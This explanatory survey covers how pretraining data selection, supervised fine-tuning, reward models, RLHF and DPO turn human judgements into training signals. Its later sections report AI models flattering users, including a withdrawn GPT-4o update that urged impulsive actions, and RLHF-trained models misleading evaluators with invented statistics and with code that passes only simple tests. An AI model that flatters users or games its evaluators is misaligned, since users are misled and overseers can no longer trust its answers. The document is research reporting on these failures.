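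They also found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for finding good training data. In this field, quality mostly means usefulness for the model. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of usefulness, which is itself only a proxy for benchmark scores. People therefore influence the data more by choosing the benchmarks than by judging the text, because developers keep whichever filter raises benchmark scores.

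### What the classifiers prefer

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples in DataComp-LM's classifier as synthetic instructions with responses, plus questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with the answers that got the most karma. The Olmo 3 team used the same two sources and added two collections of chatbot conversations. Its classifier therefore gives higher scores to web pages that resemble an assistant's answers, before the model is trained to be an assistant.

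A quality classifier can give low scores to good text whose style differs from that of its examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier trained on DataComp-LM's examples gave some well-written, informative pages, including news articles, almost no chance of being good. The Olmo 3 team ranked pages only against others on the same topic, which should prevent the filter from removing a whole subject. But the team did not separate pages by format, so news reports about politics may still have ranked below explanations of politics.

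Different classifiers also disagree. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on DataComp-LM's and found that only 368 websites appeared in the top 1,000 for both. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's developers had already started training a model when they noticed that their classifiers were mistakenly giving high scores to translated advertisements and everyday conversations. They added a filter that removed 10.6% of the tokens from the version of the data they released.

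Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the narrowness of a single score by rating writing, logic, knowledge and other qualities separately. They had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a small model on those labels to do the scoring. They then sampled for variety as well as quality. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the selected text scored 1.8% higher on average than models trained on the best earlier corpora. This modest gain suggests that the stricter filters had been discarding some useful text.

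### Setting the proportions

After cleaning and scoring the text, developers decide how much of each kind to use. Many adjust the mixture by hand and have little way to know whether a better one exists, according to Ai2's *Olmix* (2026). For Olmo 3, the team sorted web pages into 24 topics and used an automatic procedure to choose the proportions.

It trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens in different mixtures, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. From these results it fitted a formula fₖ for each of K tasks, which predicts the loss on that task for any list of proportions p. It then looked for the proportions with the lowest average:

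minimize (1/K) × Σ fₖ(p)

The search excluded mixtures that would repeat any source more than about four to seven times. For web text, the resulting mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a test with larger models, the new mixture improved performance on most of the 54 tasks but slightly reduced it on 13.

People chose the tasks that the automatic calculation optimizes for. When the team optimized for mathematics alone, the loss on mathematics answers was 0.586 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.617 for the all-round mixture and 0.719 for the natural proportions. A team that cared more about poetry or local history could use the same procedure and get a different corpus.

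Within each topic, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated the best 5% up to seven times. In small-scale tests, this gave a lower loss than simply keeping the top pages. The final pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, and most of the rest was mathematics. The code appeared about three times. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up only 0.04%.

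These choices enter the training objective as weights. If r(d) is the number of times document d appears, and loss(d) is the total next-token loss over its tokens, then pretraining tries to reduce:

Σ r(d) × loss(d)

Calculating loss(d) requires no labels, but a rule or classifier determines r(d), which is zero for a page it rejects and up to about seven for one it rates highly.

Training on text selected this way can still reasonably be called self-supervised. The rules discarded more than 210 billion documents for about $11,300 in computing costs, and hardly anyone read any of them. Selection also gives much looser control than labelling, because it can make a kind of page rare or common but cannot correct a false sentence on a page that stays. However, a single threshold can affect billions of examples rather than the one a label affects, so it would be misleading to say that the model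 simply learned from the web as it is.

### Answers already in the text

The text that a model learns to predict sometimes consists of answers that people have approved. When a popular Reddit answer follows a question in the corpus, the model learns to predict the answer that readers voted for. Encyclopedia articles include other people's corrections, and mathematics pages contain worked solutions. Developers look for such text. FineMath, a source of mathematics pages in Olmo 3's corpus, uses a scorer that rates pages partly on the quality of their step-by-step solutions, according to *EngGPT2*. The pretraining data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) still relies partly on old Reddit votes because it includes OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's corpus.

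Developers also have models rewrite pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a Qwen3 model reworded web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Rewording may make facts easier to retrieve, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. Developers can also use the prompts to influence the sentences themselves, which they can't do by selecting pages.

Developers shape the text most heavily in the late phase of pretraining. Of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix, about 58% came from sources that the team classifies as synthetic. For one of these sources, the team used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions with answers. In a short test run, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8, though mathematics scores fell slightly. For another source, the team generated 100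 similar problems from each of 7,500 practice problems in a mathematics benchmark.

About 14% of the mix consisted of instructions with responses or written-out reasoning, the kinds of data that developers used to keep for post-training. The team also trained a version without these data on the same number of tokens. Including them raised the average base-model score from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Other developers use far more. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists about 351 billion tokens from a single instruction-style collection in the final training phase, over three times the size of Olmo 3's entire mid-training mix.

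Choosing the proportions involves trade-offs here as well. With a mix that favoured mathematics, code and reasoning, Olmo 3 scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on general question answering. With a mix that favoured questions and instructions, it scored 27.5 on mathematics and 72.5 on question answering. The team chose a compromise that scored 57.3 and 73.1.

Gains from training on quiz-like data call for some caution because the benchmarks use a similar format. NVIDIA's developers generated questions modelled on the training sections of public benchmarks, leaving out the test sections. Adding these questions to the training data raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Some of that increase may reflect practice with the format. It is also common for benchmark questions to leak into training data. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test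 or validation sets in existing training collections. After they removed them, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, did not change on others, and rose on one mathematics benchmark.

Models learn values as well as facts from some of this material. NVIDIA's pretraining data includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations, built from existing datasets of social norms. A Qwen3 model wrote the reasoning that accompanies them. The next token in these examples can be part of an answer that someone already marked as morally right, so this is supervised learning even though it happens during pretraining.

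## How human demonstrations and ratings become training signals

The moral questions in NVIDIA's pretraining data come with an answer that someone has marked as right. Similarly, every example in supervised fine-tuning and preference learning includes either an answer to imitate or a judgement between answers. To use these examples, developers have to turn them into a number that training can raise or lower, which loses much of what the person who wrote the answer or made the judgement knew or meant.

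### Learning from example answers

A base model reproduces the spread of what people write, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is not enough for an assistant. Developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to state it in half of its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct remedy. The program joins each prompt and its example answer into one text and has the model predict the next token, as in pretraining, but it counts the loss only on the tokens of the answer:

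loss = −Σ log p(answer token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

A demonstration might pair the prompt "Do antibiotics help a cold?" with the answer "No, viruses cause colds." If the model gives "No" a low probability after the question, training raises that probability. The probability it gives "cold" in the question does not affect the loss, because the assistant is not meant to learn to write users' questions. The model still uses the prompt to predict every token of the answer.

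A demonstration supplies a target at every token, but much of that information is irrelevant to whether an answer is good. "No, colds come from viruses" could be just as good as the demonstrator's answer, but the loss penalizes any difference in wording. OpenAI encountered this problem when training InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that after one pass through the demonstrations, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. The team still trained it for 16 passes because people preferred the resulting answers.

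Demonstrations also contain no examples of what to avoid. A comparison between two answers at least includes a worse one.

### From a choice to a score

In preference learning, the fine-tuned model first writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the best one. Developers then train a reward model on many of these comparisons. They usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned model and swap its final layer, which produces token probabilities, for one that produces a single number.

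Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. Developers get from choices to numbers with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

P(A preferred to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula converts this into a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. In either case, training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The push is stronger when the rater's choice was less likely, and is proportional to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

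Only the difference between the scores affects the probability. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The difference between two answers' reward scores also depends on how often raters prefer one answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1, whether those raters found A slightly clearer or thought B was dangerous. If 99 choose A, the loss is lowest at a difference of 4.6, even if all of them thought the answers were nearly equal. Some developers try to correct for this. For Llama 2, Meta had raters mark four degrees of preference and trained the reward model to score answers further apart when the preference was stronger.

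### Training for reward without drifting too far

The developers then use reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the language model's answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximize is, on average:

r(x, y) − β × ln [p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one, and it grows as the model makes the answer more probable than it was under the starting model. The constant β scales this penalty. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model now gives each of them twice its original probability. The logarithm of the probability ratio is about 69. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 1.39, which is more than the gap between the two answers scored above.

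Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable if the language model's answers differ too much from those. Without the penalty, the language model may also settle on one high-scoring answer instead of producing varied ones.

The best possible solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

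p_best(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × eʳ⁽ˣ, ʸ⁾ᐟᵝ

The ideal model reweights the starting probabilities by score. If A and B were equally probable at the start, a β of 1 would make A 2.7 times as probable as B, and a β of 0.1 would make it about 22,000 times as probable. With a small β, a moderate preference among raters can therefore become a near certainty in the model.

### Leaving out the reward model

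Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this formula also works backwards. If training reweights answers by their scores, one can read an answer's score from how much its probability has changed. They put this change into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the score. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a winning answer w and a losing answer l is:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(w) / p_start(w)] − β ln [p(l) / p_start(l)])

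Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and all the probabilities are for answers to the same prompt. At the start of training the probabilities haven't changed, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. If β is 0.1 and training raises the logarithm of the winner's probability by 4 and lowers the loser's by 6, the difference is 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, which again corresponds to a 73% chance and a loss of 0.31.

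DPO trains a model without a separate reward model, reinforcement learning, or new answers written by the model during training. It still needs preference comparisons between answers, and it still uses the starting model to limit how far the trained model drifts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the drift penalty as implicit in DPO's comparison of the trained model with the starting model.

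The drawback of this simplification is that the model learns only from a fixed set of answers and gets no feedback on its current ones. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. But when NVIDIA's developers compared the methods on similar data, they found a form of reinforcement learning substantially better. For Qwen2, Alibaba's team combined training on fixed data with feedback on the model's current answers. They first ran DPO on existing comparisons, then had the model write new answers, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those.

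Developers with a fixed annotation budget have to decide how to divide it between demonstrations and comparisons. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put human annotation at $0.50 to $1 per example, at least a thousand times the computing cost of training on it. They found that the exact split did not matter much. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best result on most tasks.

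### InstructGPT as a complete case

The InstructGPT paper describes its human data in a level of detail that few later developers have matched. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers screened applicants by checking how often the applicants' rankings and sensitivity labels agreed with their own, and by grading the answers applicants wrote to delicate prompts.

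| Stage | Prompts used for training | What the labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000, mostly from labellers | Example answers |
| Reward model | About 33,000, mostly from customers | A ranking of four to nine answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000, all from customers | Nothing |

Ranking several answers at once saves labour, because a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt together. Labellers could declare ties, which the team left out of training.

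In the last stage, the model wrote 256,000 answers to the 31,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored them. The reward model lets a modest number of human rankings guide a much larger amount of training. The process also damaged some abilities, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back in repaired more of this damage than raising the drift penalty did, but neither repaired all of it.

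Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the supplied text.

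Many of the prompts were requests to write or brainstorm something, and GPT-3 often failed to follow them, so the small InstructGPT model's better ratings don't mean it knew more. Both the raters and the model had learned what an assistant's answer should look like. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size, although the larger versions improved.

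InstructGPT learned from the judgements of 40 carefully screened people, so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether others would also prefer its outputs. New labellers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did. The team also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on data from the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the training labellers to 69.6% on the others. The new labellers came from the same companies as the original ones, however, so these results are much weaker evidence about the public than about other contractors.

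### Whose judgement the model learns

Labellers follow instructions when they choose between answers. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. In that evaluation, they could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. The same labeller could therefore have chosen a friendly but slightly wrong answer about antibiotics during training and rejected it during the final evaluation.

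The instructions given to labellers can also affect how a model answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, and only later suggested that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

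OpenAI's researchers say the model learned their preferences as well as the labellers', because they wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had some influence, because they supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. OpenAI had drawn its first customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines what five companies had published about six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Nearly all aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The developers most likely chose these aims on behalf of their companies, though in half of the cases the documents don't confirm this. Developers varied in how closely they directed their raters. In 2022, Anthropic's team mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping for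 a diversity of views. For Llama 2, Meta's team gave safety raters and helpfulness raters separate guidelines.

Preference datasets have grown, from about 160,000 comparisons in the data that Anthropic released to about 1.4 million for Llama 2, but companies have disclosed less about them. For later models, Chalkidis found little or nothing on how companies chose raters, what instructions they gave them or how many comparisons they collected. This doesn't show whether the practices themselves have changed.

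*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons made by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not use a language model.

The guidelines for this dataset, which run to several pages, told raters to judge overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters were to consider length only when two answers were otherwise equal, and then to prefer the shorter one. They also had to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, which would have excluded a question about what to take for a cold. A reward model trained on this dataset therefore has to apply what it learned from other questions to ones like these.

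Rating guidelines can lead a reward model to score responses on qualities that a later test doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues asked raters of code to consider comments and style as well as whether a program worked. A reward model trained only on those ratings did worse on two coding tests than one trained on all the English data. The tests counted only correctness, so the lower scores may reflect the choice of tests as much as the quality of the ratings.

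### What happens when raters disagree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted a labeller's choice 72.4% of the time, about as well as another labeller would have. To save money, the team had most comparisons judged by a single labeller each, so it usually could not see which prompts people disagreed about.

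For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three ratings that were closest together and averaged them, or discarded the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five people give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The team keeps 2, 2 and 3, whose average rounds to 2, so the second answer is labeled as better even though two of the five people preferred the first. The dataset has a very high agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the score was calculated only from the ratings left after filtering.

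Whether such filtering is reasonable depends on why people disagree. If two raters out of five missed a factual error, dropping their ratings makes the label more accurate. But if they wanted a different kind of answer, dropping their ratings removes a legitimate preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with caveats.

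The mathematics makes this worse than simple outvoting. A 60% majority for the direct style corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41. If both styles were initially equally common and β is 0.1, the ideal solution uses the direct style about 98% of the time. Training moves the model towards that point but usually stops before reaching it. Pretraining on text with the same 60–40 split would have taught the model to reproduce the split.

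*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly argues that training on merged labels gives a model the same reward for taking a side whether raters nearly all agreed or split almost evenly. It recommends publishing each rater's label. Researchers have also tried training separate reward models for groups of raters with similar preferences, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that small groups supply too little data, while large ones hide disagreements among their members.

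Some evidence suggests that the differences between raters are real. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences between answers depend on the person and the context. Ouyang and colleagues had already accepted that no single model could suit everyone, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text mainly affects them. That would be fairer in some cases, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

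### What one comparison leaves out

Suppose a rater sees two answers to the question of whether antibiotics help with a cold. The first is "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only work on bacteria." The second is "Antibiotics can help if a cold lasts more than a few days." The rater picks the first because it is true, but the comparison records only which answer won. The first answer also begins with "No", mentions bacteria and gives a reason, and a reward model could reduce its loss on this example by scoring any of those features more highly. Only other comparisons, in which a false answer begins with "No" or a true one gives no reason, can separate these features from truth.

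Developers often collect more feedback than they use in training. InstructGPT's labellers marked whether each answer made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's training formula uses only which answer ranked higher. The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice. By a rough count of keywords, 49% of these explanations mentioned correctness, about as many mentioned clarity, and 31% mentioned length or detail. The team trained its conventional reward models on the ratings without the explanations.

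One test compared correct answers with answers containing deliberately inserted errors. The reward model trained on English ratings preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer, even though the guidelines had told raters not to favour length. For the model trained on ratings in other languages, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Longer answers may have tended to be more complete in the English data, making length a useful clue to quality. The next section covers the effects of such clues on finished assistants, including flattery.

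The answer that raters prefer is not necessarily good. NVIDIA's guidelines include an example with two answers to the question of who won the 2024 European football championship. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first because the user asked about the winner, but DPO would then push up the probability of the whole answer, including the wrong date and city.

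Some methods keep more of what the rater knows. For Llama 3, raters could edit the answer they had chosen, which gave the model a better one to learn from. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had people comment on answers, asked a model to revise the answers using those comments, and trained on the best revisions. This works only if the model can follow the comments. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the smallest.

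Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. The best of these reached 84.2% on the test with inserted errors, compared with 82.4% for the best conventional model. But each judgement took over 100 times as much computing power, which they consider impractical for a stage of training that needs a score for every answer.

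## Flattery, stock phrases and confident errors as results of training

A reward model can learn to overvalue an answer's agreement with the user, as well as its length. A model that agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophantic. The evidence only partly supports the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to do this.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

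*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, for Llama 2.

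"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data to see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A simple statistical model used these features to predict the raters' choices and got 71.3% right on new comparisons, about as many as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of winning. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

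Sharma and colleagues also tested how the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored answers about 266 common misconceptions. It gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

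Reinforcement learning made some forms of sycophancy worse in Claude 2, including biased feedback and repeating a user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too. Using the same reward model instead to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model made two of the three measured forms less common.

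Sycophancy is hard to measure partly because agreement is often correct. If a user says that antibiotics don't help a cold, the assistant should agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this method to three sets of human comparisons.

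| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. It also depends on who rates the answers. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer had a 2.3-point disadvantage.

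These results weaken the explanation that raters just enjoy flattery. They don't rule out an effect on training, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the comparisons. A reward model trained on many examples where the user is correct may learn to reward agreement, even when the user is wrong.

Sycophancy can also come from a model that supplies the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it can spread through neutral preference data, depending on which teacher model generated the answers. Rubrics for AI judges can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each rubric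 and on its opposite. Models trained to show the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the gap is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

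OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can click a button without checking the answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that this feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

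OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' positive reactions. The trial had the same weakness as the thumbs data, because users could judge whether they liked the answers more easily than whether the answers were good for them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added a reward aimed at sycophancy, which the GPT-5 system card documents.

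Memory can worsen sycophancy even without further training. OpenAI had seen this in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a similar effect in 14 models. When they put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often this happens in real use.

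Commercial pressure does not seem to be making assistants steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. In their main experiment, with 1,500 people, an ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Another version was instructed to be more sycophantic, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some agreement without wanting more, which would explain why both flattery and complaints about it persist.

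### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

Flattery is fairly easy to notice, at least when it is directed at someone else. More seriously, training on human approval may make wrong answers harder to recognize. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people check a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers compared the participants' judgements with known answers for 250 questions per task.

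The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from votes in Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
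|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. Evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they were not being lazy.

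Wen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that, during training on the reading task, the language model received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Because the language model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, training could reward little except persuasive argument. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

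Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments. Wen's team replied that limiting the information was realistic, because human judges often don't see everything either.

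The evaluators' results are still valid, but they apply to a narrower situation than "standard RLHF". They show what can happen when the reward depends on how an answer looks and contains almost no information about whether it is correct. Developers can usually avoid cutting off the text, but they have more trouble avoiding the same problem when a task is too long or difficult for raters to check.

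### How a reward spreads a word

Assistants also overuse certain words, and "delve" became the best-known example in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward looked for the cause in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), and their tests on Llama models were consistent with a role for RLHF. They suggest that hurried raters may judge an answer partly by its vocabulary because that is faster than judging its content. However, participants in their experiment seemed to treat "delve" differently from the other overused words, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. Without access to ChatGPT's training data, Juzek and Ward could not trace the word to a particular reward.

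*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models had started to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and increased again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that "Nerdy", a personality users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To find other causes, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, the creatures also became more common without those instructions,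 by nearly the same proportion.

Some of the model's own answers then became example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model learned the habit too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product against mentioning the creatures.

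This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for "delve", because OpenAI could examine the reward itself and watch the habit grow. The habit is also harder to assign to a single training stage, because a reward started it and supervised fine-tuning could then pass it on.

### Why stories become more alike

A related fault is that assistants give similar answers when many different ones would do. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had base models and their post-trained versions write many stories starting with "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes. The researchers then measured variety using entropy:

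H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of stories with a given label z, such as a particular location. Entropy is zero if every story has the same location and rises as the stories spread over more locations.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, larger models wrote less varied stories. This happened in both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, at sizes up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

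Preference learning can reduce variety, since it can turn a modest majority preference into a near certainty. But Springer and colleagues also found a loss of variety in models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. A model learns both the form of an assistant's answer and the limited range of subjects in the examples. Models that fitted the examples more closely or trained on more of them wrote less varied stories. Larger models fit the examples better, which would explain why they lose more variety.

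The researchers' remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing of the answer:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(plan | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, plan)

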